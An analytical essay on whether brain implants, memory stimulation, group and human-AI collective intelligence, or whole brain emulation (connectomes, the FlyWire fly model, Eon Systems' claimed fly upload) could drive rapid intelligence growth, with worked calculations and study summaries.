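Zheng and Meister's figures are based on people's physical actions. Jiang accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, and that its size is an open question. But he expects gains to flatten out because a person still has to form each thought and decide to express it. A decoder that reads deeper into the brain will also find words that the person considered and rejected. If the user has to approve each word, approval will limit the speed, but without it the machine may express things the user never meant to say.

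Angle, the founder of Paradromics, disputes the lesson some people draw from the low figure. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, higher than the calculation above mainly because it allows less for how predictable language is. Angle imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left or right hoop depending on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The choice is worth one bit, but the player also takes in the picture, aims, throws and feels the ball leave the hand. Reducing the game to the word "left" would lose nearly everything that makes it worth playing.

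This is a good argument for giving paralysed people rich control and sensation, but a weaker one that implants can make people more intelligent, because a vivid experience of throwing doesn't show that the player could make decisions faster.

Angle also points out that a slow output can require a fast recording. A speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. So Neuralink and Paradromics have good reason to add electrodes even if Zheng and Meister are right. They should expect the extra electrodes to make communication more reliable, but perhaps not to make thinking much faster.

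An implant could directly test whether the brain's internal stream is faster than behaviour suggests. It must be faster if implant users consistently beat the fastest typists and speakers at getting new ideas across. Nick's score doesn't show this, because people using a mouse average 8 to 10 and skilled mouse users score higher.

Even an instant link would shorten only the time people spend communicating with a computer. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the day typing, clicking and dictating. By Amdahl's law, removing all of that time would make the researcher at most 1.11 times as fast. Capable AI agents may reduce the benefit further, since a sentence of instructions can start hours of work.

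Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company has published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. For someone who can neither speak nor type, this is a great gain in ability. A healthy person could give Grok the same commands by speaking, so any intelligence the pair has still comes from the person and Grok.

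### Could a brain learn a new input?

Bostrom's objection depends on the assumption that a brain has to handle new data with the machinery it already has. A brain that is still growing might build some of the machinery it needs. Vinge noted that implanting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers in an adult brain would not work, and suggested having the grid in place while an embryo's brain developed. He proposed trying this in animals and expected no gains in intelligence in the first years of research.

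Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve that carries sound, offer some encouragement. Children who are born deaf usually learn to understand speech much better if they get one early. Their brains learn to use a crude electrical signal that no ear would produce. But the signal arrives by an existing nerve and carries a kind of information that human brains evolved to process. Expecting a child's brain to make good use of, say, a direct feed from a database is a much bigger step.

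Apart from the ethics of experimenting on embryos, the approach would also be a very slow route to a singularity. A thousandfold gain at k = 1.5 takes about 17 cycles, which would last about 340 years if each generation needs twenty years to grow up.

Others hope to write skills straight into an adult brain. Jiang argues that a physical skill isn't stored in a form that anyone could copy, because one pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang's argument doesn't cover facts and abstract ideas, which would matter more to a scientist. But Bostrom's point about brain-to-brain transfer applies to them, since each brain represents concepts in its own way and there is no standard format for writing them.

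### Memory stimulation

The most direct attempts to improve thinking with electrodes focus on memory. The participants are people with epilepsy whose doctors have already placed electrodes in their brains to find where seizures begin.

Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. While patients memorised images, the researchers recorded activity in one part of it and used a mathematical model to predict what another part should do when memory worked well. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern. In this small pilot, patients' memory scores rose by roughly 35%.

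Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) tested a simpler system on 25 patients. It detected brain activity that suggested a patient was about to fail to memorise a word, and stimulated the side of the brain at those moments. Patients recalled about 15% more words.

Both results seem to depend on getting the place, timing or pattern right. When Jacobs and colleagues (2016) applied ordinary stimulation to the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients, the patients' memory got worse.

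The successful trials also don't show whether stimulation could take anyone beyond normal ability. Epilepsy often damages memory, so these patients had more room to improve than a healthy person would. Ezzyat and colleagues' device worked by helping when memory was working poorly, which could make people remember more consistently without improving their best performance. A scientist might benefit from either kind of improvement, but remembering words from a list is a small part of scientific work.

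Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. A trial to test this would be hard to justify, because the volunteers would face the risks of brain surgery for an uncertain gain. Stimulation through the scalp requires no surgery, so it is easier to test on healthy people. Grover and colleagues (2022) gave weak alternating currents to healthy people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on four consecutive days. The participants' recall of word lists improved, and the improvement lasted at least a month. This is evidence of a cognitive gain in healthy people, but recall declines with age, so younger people might not gain as much.

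### Would better implants lead to better implants?

If an implant saved its designers all of the 10% of their time they spend communicating with computers, which is a generous assumption, k would be 1.11. Cycles would then get shorter only if each new implant were less than 11% harder to develop than the last. The gain would also come only once, because designers who already communicate instantly have no such time left to save.

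New hardware can advance only as fast as surgery and trials allow. Neuralink gave its first participant an implant in January 2024, and almost three years later it was still testing the device. Software can change much faster. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had pretrained decoders on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and Card and colleagues improved their participant's decoder several times without moving his electrodes. A company could repeat such updates every few weeks. But each update brings the decoder closer to capturing everything the user is trying to say, and once it does, further gains would require the user to think faster.

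## Can connected people think better than their best member?

A group can sometimes solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, and connecting people in better ways might amplify this ability without changing anyone's brain. Researchers call a group's ability to solve problems together its *collective intelligence*. Vinge's network route and Bostrom's collective superintelligence both depend on it.

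A group's result can be judged against that of its average member or its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, uses *weak synergy* for a team that does at least as well as its average member and *strong synergy* for one that at least matches its best member. A group that achieves only weak synergy could have done better by giving the problem to its best member, provided it knew who that was.

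A group can do better than its best member by pooling judgements so that errors cancel out, dividing up the work, or having members correct each other's mistakes.

### Pooling independent judgements

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic result on pooling in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it covers a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. In the simplest version, each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters N, the majority is right with probability

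P = sum, over every k greater than N/2, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them are right, and chance rarely moves that number down to 50. If each voter were right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic would make the majority wrong about 98% of the time.

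Real voters read the same newspapers and make some of the same mistakes. If the average correlation between their votes is r, a common approximation treats N voters as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent voters, whose majority is right about 73% of the time. Adding more voters hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is ten here. An expert who is right 80% of the time would beat a crowd of any size.

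The 73% applies when people share errors because some questions are more misleading than others. Suppose the proportion of people who get a question right varies in a bell curve around 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Any two people's votes then have a correlation of about 0.1. On about a quarter of the questions, most people are wrong, and even an enormous crowd will vote for the wrong answer. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a different case with the same correlation, in which everybody copies a single answer one time in ten and votes independently the rest of the time. By its formula, 101 voters would then be right about 94% of the time, so occasional copying does much less harm than a misconception that most people share.

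Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence conflict. One reason is that people become more competent by learning from the same sources, which also makes their mistakes more alike. They accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions. The Internet lets people look up what they don't know, but it also exposes millions of them to the same errors.

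### Dividing the work and catching errors

Many problems have no short list of answers to vote on. One example is the code in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, participants proposed an equation in letters, saw the answer in letters, and guessed at part of the code. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* reports that the study had 760 participants and that pairs did no better than two separate people.

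This is good evidence of strong synergy, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Results on other puzzles have been less impressive. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four trying to work out a hidden rule found it only about as often as the second-best of four people working alone. They matched the best individual at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out, so they seem to have been better at catching errors than at recognising the correct rule.

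Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, asked individuals and groups to assign students to dormitory rooms. Students valued the rooms differently, and some could not share. Harder versions of the task had more students, rooms and constraints. According to MIT Sloan's *When two heads aren’t better than one*, individuals produced better solutions for the time spent on simple versions, while teams did so on complex ones. Without a deadline, the best individuals did as well as teams even on complex versions, so the teams' main advantage over them was speed. Teams also explored a wider range of solutions but chose the best one less often, and they lost time reaching agreement.

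One person could do the whole task in these experiments, but larger organisations do things that no individual could. The best engineer at a chip company could not design and manufacture a modern chip alone in a lifetime. In that sense, connected people have been thinking better than their best member for thousands of years. A singularity by this route would depend on how much more they would gain from better connections, and on whether those gains would speed up the next improvement.

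### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general factor called g. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c. If c exists, a tool that raised it would make groups better at nearly everything, perhaps including designing further tools.

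Researchers tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and planned a shopping trip together, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, which is within the usual range for individual intelligence tests. This factor had a correlation of 0.52 with the groups' results at checkers, while the members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. The second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor that accounted for 44% of the variation.

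Groups scored higher on c when members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the emotion test. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a group take turns would raise its c. Woolley and colleagues suggested that it would be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than an individual's, and asked whether better electronic tools could help.

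*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis in favour of c. It pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. According to Carnegie Mellon University, how a group worked together predicted c about twice as well as its members' individual skill did. All the studies were the research team's own, and the team included Woolley.

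In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the attempts to reproduce the c factor. Every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Across 857 groups, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, so it accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups. Members' average intelligence correlated even more weakly with performance, at 0.06, but this figure came from only five samples. Earlier reviews covering more studies of groups had put that correlation at 0.28.

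Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached the opposite conclusion from Woolley. In their experiments, members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences in group intelligence. They tested only about a hundred groups, so their estimate is uncertain too. If they are right, groups become smarter mostly by recruiting smarter people, and c adds little to what psychologists already knew.

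Later work has also split the factor up. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (*High-performing teams*, 2024) found that two factors fit the data from 29 student groups better than a single factor did. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (*The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, 2025) analysed a dataset the same size as the 2021 one and now favour a hierarchical model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning. Some groups clearly work together better than others, but the evidence for a single quantity that a tool could raise is weak. The research also compares small groups with one another, so a group could score highly on c and still do worse than its best member.

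### Linking brains directly

A more literal way to connect people is to link their brains. In 2013 a team at the University of Washington used a signal from one person's brain to trigger a movement in another person. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to three people, without surgery.

The three played a game like Tetris, in which they had to decide whether to rotate a falling block. Two "Senders" could see the whole screen. The "Receiver," who controlled the block, could not see the gap it had to fill. The system worked like this:

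1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed at 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 for "do not rotate."
2. Electrodes on the Sender's scalp picked up brain activity at the same frequency, and a computer turned it into a yes or a no.
3. A magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head then produced a flash of light in the Receiver's vision for a yes and nothing for a no.
4. The Receiver chose by looking at one of two lights as well. The Senders saw the choice and could send a correction before the block landed.

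Five groups played 16 rounds each and were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The software reversed one Sender's advice in some rounds, so that it was wrong in ten of the 16, as a test of whether the Receivers could learn whom to trust. They gradually came to follow the reliable Sender.

The groups did significantly worse than their reliable Senders, so BrainNet did not achieve strong synergy. It also transmitted only roughly 12 bits in the whole session, about as much as one second of ordinary conversation. Each of the reliable Sender's 32 decisions conveyed about 0.34 bits to the Receiver, and each of the unreliable Sender's 32 conveyed about 0.05.

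BrainNet showed that people can combine signals sent straight to their brains. It provided no evidence that this helps them think better than talking does, and the field does not seem to have moved far beyond it. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of possible uses for faster wireless networks, still uses BrainNet as its example and treats an "Internet of Brains" as an idea for the future. Implants could send information from a brain much faster, but nobody yet knows how to write a complex idea into a brain. Even if that became possible, people who shared every thought might also share more of each other's mistakes.

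### Did the Internet wake up?

The idea of a worldwide mind is older than the Internet. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain," a permanent encyclopaedia that would gather everyone's knowledge in one place and keep it up to date. In the 1980s the writer Peter Russell popularised the phrase "global brain," comparing people linked by telecommunications to the cells of a nervous system. In the 1990s the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and his colleagues proposed that links between web pages should grow stronger with use, as connections between neurons do, so that the web would learn from the people browsing it.

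Twelve years after suggesting that networks might "wake up," Vinge (2005) still listed an Internet with "unquestioned life and intelligence" as a possible path to the Singularity. He also claimed, more modestly, that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom and that technology could draw on it a little at a time.

There is no agreed test for whether a network is conscious, so it is easier to ask whether the Internet made people solve problems much faster. Much of what Heylighen wanted came about. Search engines learn from links and clicks, and Wikipedia is close to what Wells described. But in the United States, growth in output per hour rose to about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, then fell back to about 1.5% a year until the pandemic. Economists attribute part of the temporary rise to information technology. Over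 the same years, research productivity kept falling in the industries Bloom and colleagues studied.

The Internet may have helped despite these figures. Growth might have been slower without it, and economic statistics largely leave out the value of free services such as search and Wikipedia. But if better connections had sped up the invention of still better connections enough to cause a runaway, growth should have kept accelerating after 2004. Connecting a few billion people looks more like a large one-time gain.

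The Internet may have mattered most as a source of training data, a role Vinge's list leaves out. It gathered an enormous amount of human writing in a form computers could read, and AI companies used that writing to train language models.

### An explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that greater intelligence has always come from new ways of organising many minds, so people are wrong to picture the singularity as a single mind improving itself. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on existing knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the whole system did for the economy.

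Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often produce something like a debate, in which different voices question and check each other. Training made these exchanges more common even though it rewarded only correct answers, and experiments that amplified them improved accuracy. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and they imagine it growing as a city does.

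The history is plausible, but its "intelligence explosions" include changes that took thousands of years. It shows that social organisation can make people much more capable, but not that such gains come at ever shorter intervals. The result about reasoning models is also ambiguous evidence for the value of connecting people. If a single model can hold a useful debate with itself, good reasoning may depend on debate without requiring other people.

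AI agents don't yet form good teams automatically either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, agents did standard group exercises from psychology, such as ranking which items would be most useful to people lost at sea. The teams consistently matched or beat their average member but fell short of their best one. Correlated errors also limit AI teams. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula for effective voters to them. If the agents' errors had a correlation of 0.1, a trillion agents would be worth only ten independent voters. Agents can gain more by dividing up work than by voting, but someone still has to decide which of their results to trust.

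Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is poor evidence of such a society, though Evans and colleagues offer it as an early glimpse of one. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), reporters soon found that people could control the accounts and pose as agents. One researcher tried to separate people from agents by how regularly each account posted, but could only place accounts on a scale from almost certainly automated to probably human.

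### How much would come from the people?

Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but that most of the minds would not be biological. Readers of Bostrom's book had argued about this years earlier in the discussion of *SRG 4*. One wrote that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with ever better AI. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but thought that the AI's abilities would achieve nothing without human initiative.

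People might help by making different mistakes from the AI, as the doctors in Zöller and colleagues' study did, but a simple calculation suggests the gain is small. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and three people are each right 70% of the time, all independently. The best rule is to follow the AI unless all three people disagree with it, which raises accuracy from 90% to about 91%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, it takes six such people, all in agreement, to justify overruling it, and doing so reduces errors by less than 5%. People would add more on questions where they know something the AI doesn't, or where the AI's confidence estimates show when to ask them.

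Working together may also hurt performance more than it helps. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) put an AI agent in a shared workspace with human colleagues simulated by AI. The teams did no better than the agent alone, and the team with two simulated colleagues did worst, although its members exchanged more messages. Real people might have contributed more.

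People could be indispensable and still contribute little to the growth. The number of people changes slowly, while the number of agents might multiply within a few years, so most of any sudden gain would have to come from the agents. But if every project also needed a person to choose its aim or approve its result, the supply of human attention would limit how fast growth could be. With a trillion agents, there would be 125 for every person alive. If everyone spent eight hours a day supervising them, each agent would get less than four minutes of human attention a day, and doubling the number of agents would halve that.

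## How would a human mind be uploaded, and what is missing?

If a shortage of human attention held back growth, uploads (whole brain emulations of particular people) would be one remedy. Nobody has emulated the whole brain of a human or any other mammal. In March 2026 a company claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, but its engineers had to invent important parts of the fly that nobody has measured.

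The usual plan for uploading a human mind has six steps: preserve the brain, slice and image it, trace its neurons, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the resulting model with a body, and check it against the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so few people work on it.

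### Simulation and emulation

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, by any means that work, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal steps of cause and effect that lead to them. It does so at a chosen level of detail, such as whole neurons, parts of neurons or single molecules.

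Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, though, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so a model trained on it can't recover the rest.

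A model can also have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation. Lu and colleagues ran one with 86 billion neurons. They used brain scans to estimate how likely each region was to connect to every other region, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a real scan (with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex). But the scans could not show which individual neurons were connected, so the model did not reproduce any particular person's wiring or, presumably, their memories.

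### Preserving and imaging the brain

Mapping a brain destroys it. In animal experiments, researchers pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies to fix the cells in place. They cut the tissue into slabs about a millimetre thick, cut the slabs into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each section with an electron microscope. Bigger brains are harder to cut into clean slabs, and a lost section leaves a gap in every neuron that passed through it.

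The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The table shows how far researchers had got by September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped in enough detail to see synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
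| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.0001% of the brain | Hundreds |

The human sample came from a patient who was having surgery for epilepsy. It measures about 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a human brain measures 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so the sample is roughly a millionth of a brain. (Zanichelli and colleagues give both 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is about right, and the second seems to be the fraction with a percent sign added.)

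The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and record about 200 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, per second over a long run. Twenty of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take 30,000 microscopes.

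Compression could greatly reduce the storage problem. The raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes), more than a tenth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes. The largest data centres can each hold several exabytes.

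Other kinds of microscope may be cheaper. In *expansion microscopy*, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it 4 to 40 times so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer details. They can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. One team used the method to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in six and a half hours. A 91-beam electron microscope is about twelve times as fast, but far more expensive. X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue. An Asian-Pacific collaboration plans to use them to map a whole human brain, though at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses.

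### Tracing the neurons

The next step is to trace each neuron from one image slice to the next. Software does most of the tracing, using examples traced by people to learn how to group voxels that belong to the same cell. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people check and correct the results, a step called proofreading.

Even very rare tracing errors matter, because neurons are long. If sections are 20 nanometres thick, an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) passes through 50,000 images per millimetre. If the software lost track once in every 100,000 images, it would follow a one-millimetre axon correctly about 61% of the time, but a ten-millimetre axon less than 1% of the time. Some axons in the human brain are more than ten centimetres long.

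AI has made tracing neurons much faster. An early project on the fly brain needed about 11 hours of human work per neuron. FlyWire, which completed a map of an adult female fly's brain in 2024, needed about 33 person-years of proofreading for roughly 140,000 neurons, or less than half an hour each.

Mammals are much harder. Pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, have long and finely branched axons. It takes about 40 hours to proofread just the nearby branches of one such neuron in a mouse. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would take 320 million person-years. A 2025 preprint described an AI system called PATHFINDER that reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. Even then, the human cortex would take nearly four million person-years. AI would therefore have to do almost all of the proofreading, with people checking only a tiny sample.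 This may be possible, since each neuron people correct also provides training data for better software.

Another approach is to make errors easier to repair. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to give each neuron its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins. If the software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour. However, only living neurons can make the proteins, so to upload someone this way, engineered viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron in their brain before they died. A single injection into the bloodstream now reaches 5% to 20% of cells.

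### What a human connectome would cost

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the full cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because neurons vary so much. Proofreading one mouse pyramidal neuron costs about $400 in labour alone, but 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple. The brain's volume provides a rough check. At 200 million voxels per second, imaging it would take around 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running an advanced microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so imaging would cost at least $1.7 trillion, excluding the cost of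 tracing neurons. A project on that scale could presumably get its microscopes more cheaply, but both methods give a cost in the trillions.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen by a factor of 165 since the first worm brain was mapped. Another fall of that size would reduce the cost of mapping a human brain from $8.6 trillion to about $52 billion, which a large government could afford.

### From a map to a working brain

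Even a perfect connectome would not show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. The best way to find out is to record the brain's activity before preserving it. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of zebrafish larvae cover about 80% of the brain. They sample it only about once a second, but some of the fish's neurons fire around a hundred times a second.

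Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only within a millimetre or so of the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, human uploads will depend on inferring what neurons do from what they look like. Researchers would first learn the rules in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply them to larger brains. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Nobody has comparable rules for all the other properties a model needs.

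The model also needs a body, real or virtual, to provide its senses and carry out its movements. Researchers have built virtual flies with more than 60 body segments. Researchers disagree about how closely an upload's body would have to match the original. People's motor skills are tuned to their own limbs, and hormones affect their moods. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant keep their memories and personalities, so an approximate body might be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it.

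The last step is to test the model on data not used to build it. In ZAPBench, a test based on recordings of a zebrafish larva, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and must predict the next 30 seconds. The score is the average size of the error for each neuron. A perfect score is impossible, because a brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any error smaller than this natural variation.

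A human upload would be much harder to test in this way, because there would be no full recording to compare it with. Friends could judge whether the upload talked and behaved like the person, but a good simulation might pass that test too.

### What a model fly can do

The fruit fly is the best test so far of what can be done with a connectome. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. The map showed them which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours from the chemical it releases, which other researchers had predicted by applying machine learning to the images.

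They calculated the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i as

W × s_j × N_ij

where N_ij is the number of synapses, s_j is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single constant for the entire brain. Each neuron followed a simple rule known as *leaky integrate-and-fire*:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

The neuron's voltage V rises with its input and leaks back towards its resting value V_rest, at a speed that depends on the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Every neuron had the same threshold and time constant, because nobody can measure them for each cell.

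W was the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend its feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They left out the direct electrical connections between neurons, which the map doesn't show, and treated dopamine and serotonin as if they only excited other cells. In the model, neurons fired only when stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active.

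Of 164 predictions from the model that the researchers could check against real flies, 91% were correct. Troitsky Variant, a Russian science newspaper, notes that the figure falls to 84% without the tests in which researchers used light to switch chosen neurons on or off. All the predictions concerned feeding or antenna cleaning. These are close to reflexes, so the result is good evidence that wiring largely determines some simple reactions in flies. It shows much less about behaviour that depends on a fly's memory or hunger.

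### Was a fly uploaded?

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, an American startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The next day it said it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon based its brain model on the one by Shiu and colleagues. Shiu is now the company's chief engineer. He also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with four others, so its favourable account of his model isn't independent.

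Eon took the wiring, the brain model, a model of the fly's visual system and the virtual body from earlier research. It contributed the loop that joined them. The virtual world stimulated the fly's senses, the senses stimulated the brain, the brain's activity moved the body, and the movement changed what the fly sensed next.

The weakest part of the loop is the link between the brain and the legs. FlyWire covers the brain but not the muscles or the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries the brain's signals to the legs. Eon had to design its own way of turning neural activity into joint movements, and according to Troitsky Variant it partly trained this link. By mid-October, Eon had published technical notes and videos about the loop, but no peer-reviewed paper. Its announcements mentioned a figure of 95%, which does not appear in Shiu's paper. Neither that figure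 nor the 91% measures how faithfully the virtual fly copies a real one.

Less than three weeks later, a preprint from Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a lifelike walk is poor evidence for an upload. The group connected a roundworm's connectome to the same kind of virtual fly body through a small network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, walked convincingly on six legs. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons. The trained network could produce the right movements from almost any sufficiently rich activity. The group argued that a model counts as an emulation only if its parts keep their biological meaning.

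Eon's fly is more meaningful than the sphinx because its brain at least comes from the same animal as its body. It may be a partial emulation of a fly's brain, joined to a simulation of everything between the brain and the legs.

In September 2026 researchers published a map that fills one of these gaps. It covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord, and has more than 166,000 neurons. A version had been available since 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that within days of Google's announcement, programmers were training the connectome to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Others connected it to Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

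In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained why these flies are not uploads either. The programmer behind the Beat Saber fly said it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it barely used what it saw. Other programmers put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or changed the strengths of its connections until it played well. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in such cases. He adds that getting an unaltered connectome to run the whole loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem, although the nerve cord should make it easier.

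Eon gave The Decoder's readers less detail about how it would reach its next goal, a mouse brain within two years. At the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues give, imaging alone would take about forty of the fastest electron microscopes two years. A faster kind of microscope might help, but the tracing and modelling would still have to be done.

### Why wiring does not determine behaviour

Researchers have had a connectome of the roundworm, a map of its 300 neurons and their connections, for forty years, but still have no model that reproduces everything the worm does. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced attempts, includes 136 of the neurons and makes a virtual worm zigzag towards food. Some of the delay is due to poor data, because the early map combined data from several worms and a wriggling worm is hard to record. But the map also lacks several kinds of information that affect what a worm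 does.

One missing piece is the strength of each synapse. Shiu's model used the number of synapses between two neurons as a substitute, but two connections with the same number can differ in strength. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on one neuron at a time in living worms and recorded how the others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Much of the difference came from chemicals that travel between neurons outside the synapses.

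Neurons also respond differently to the same input. Some fire steadily and others in bursts, depending on the channels that let charged particles through their membranes. Electron microscopes don't show these channels. Researchers can adjust a model until it behaves correctly, but different combinations of channels and synapses can produce the same activity. A model with the wrong combination might fit all the existing data and then behave incorrectly in a new situation.

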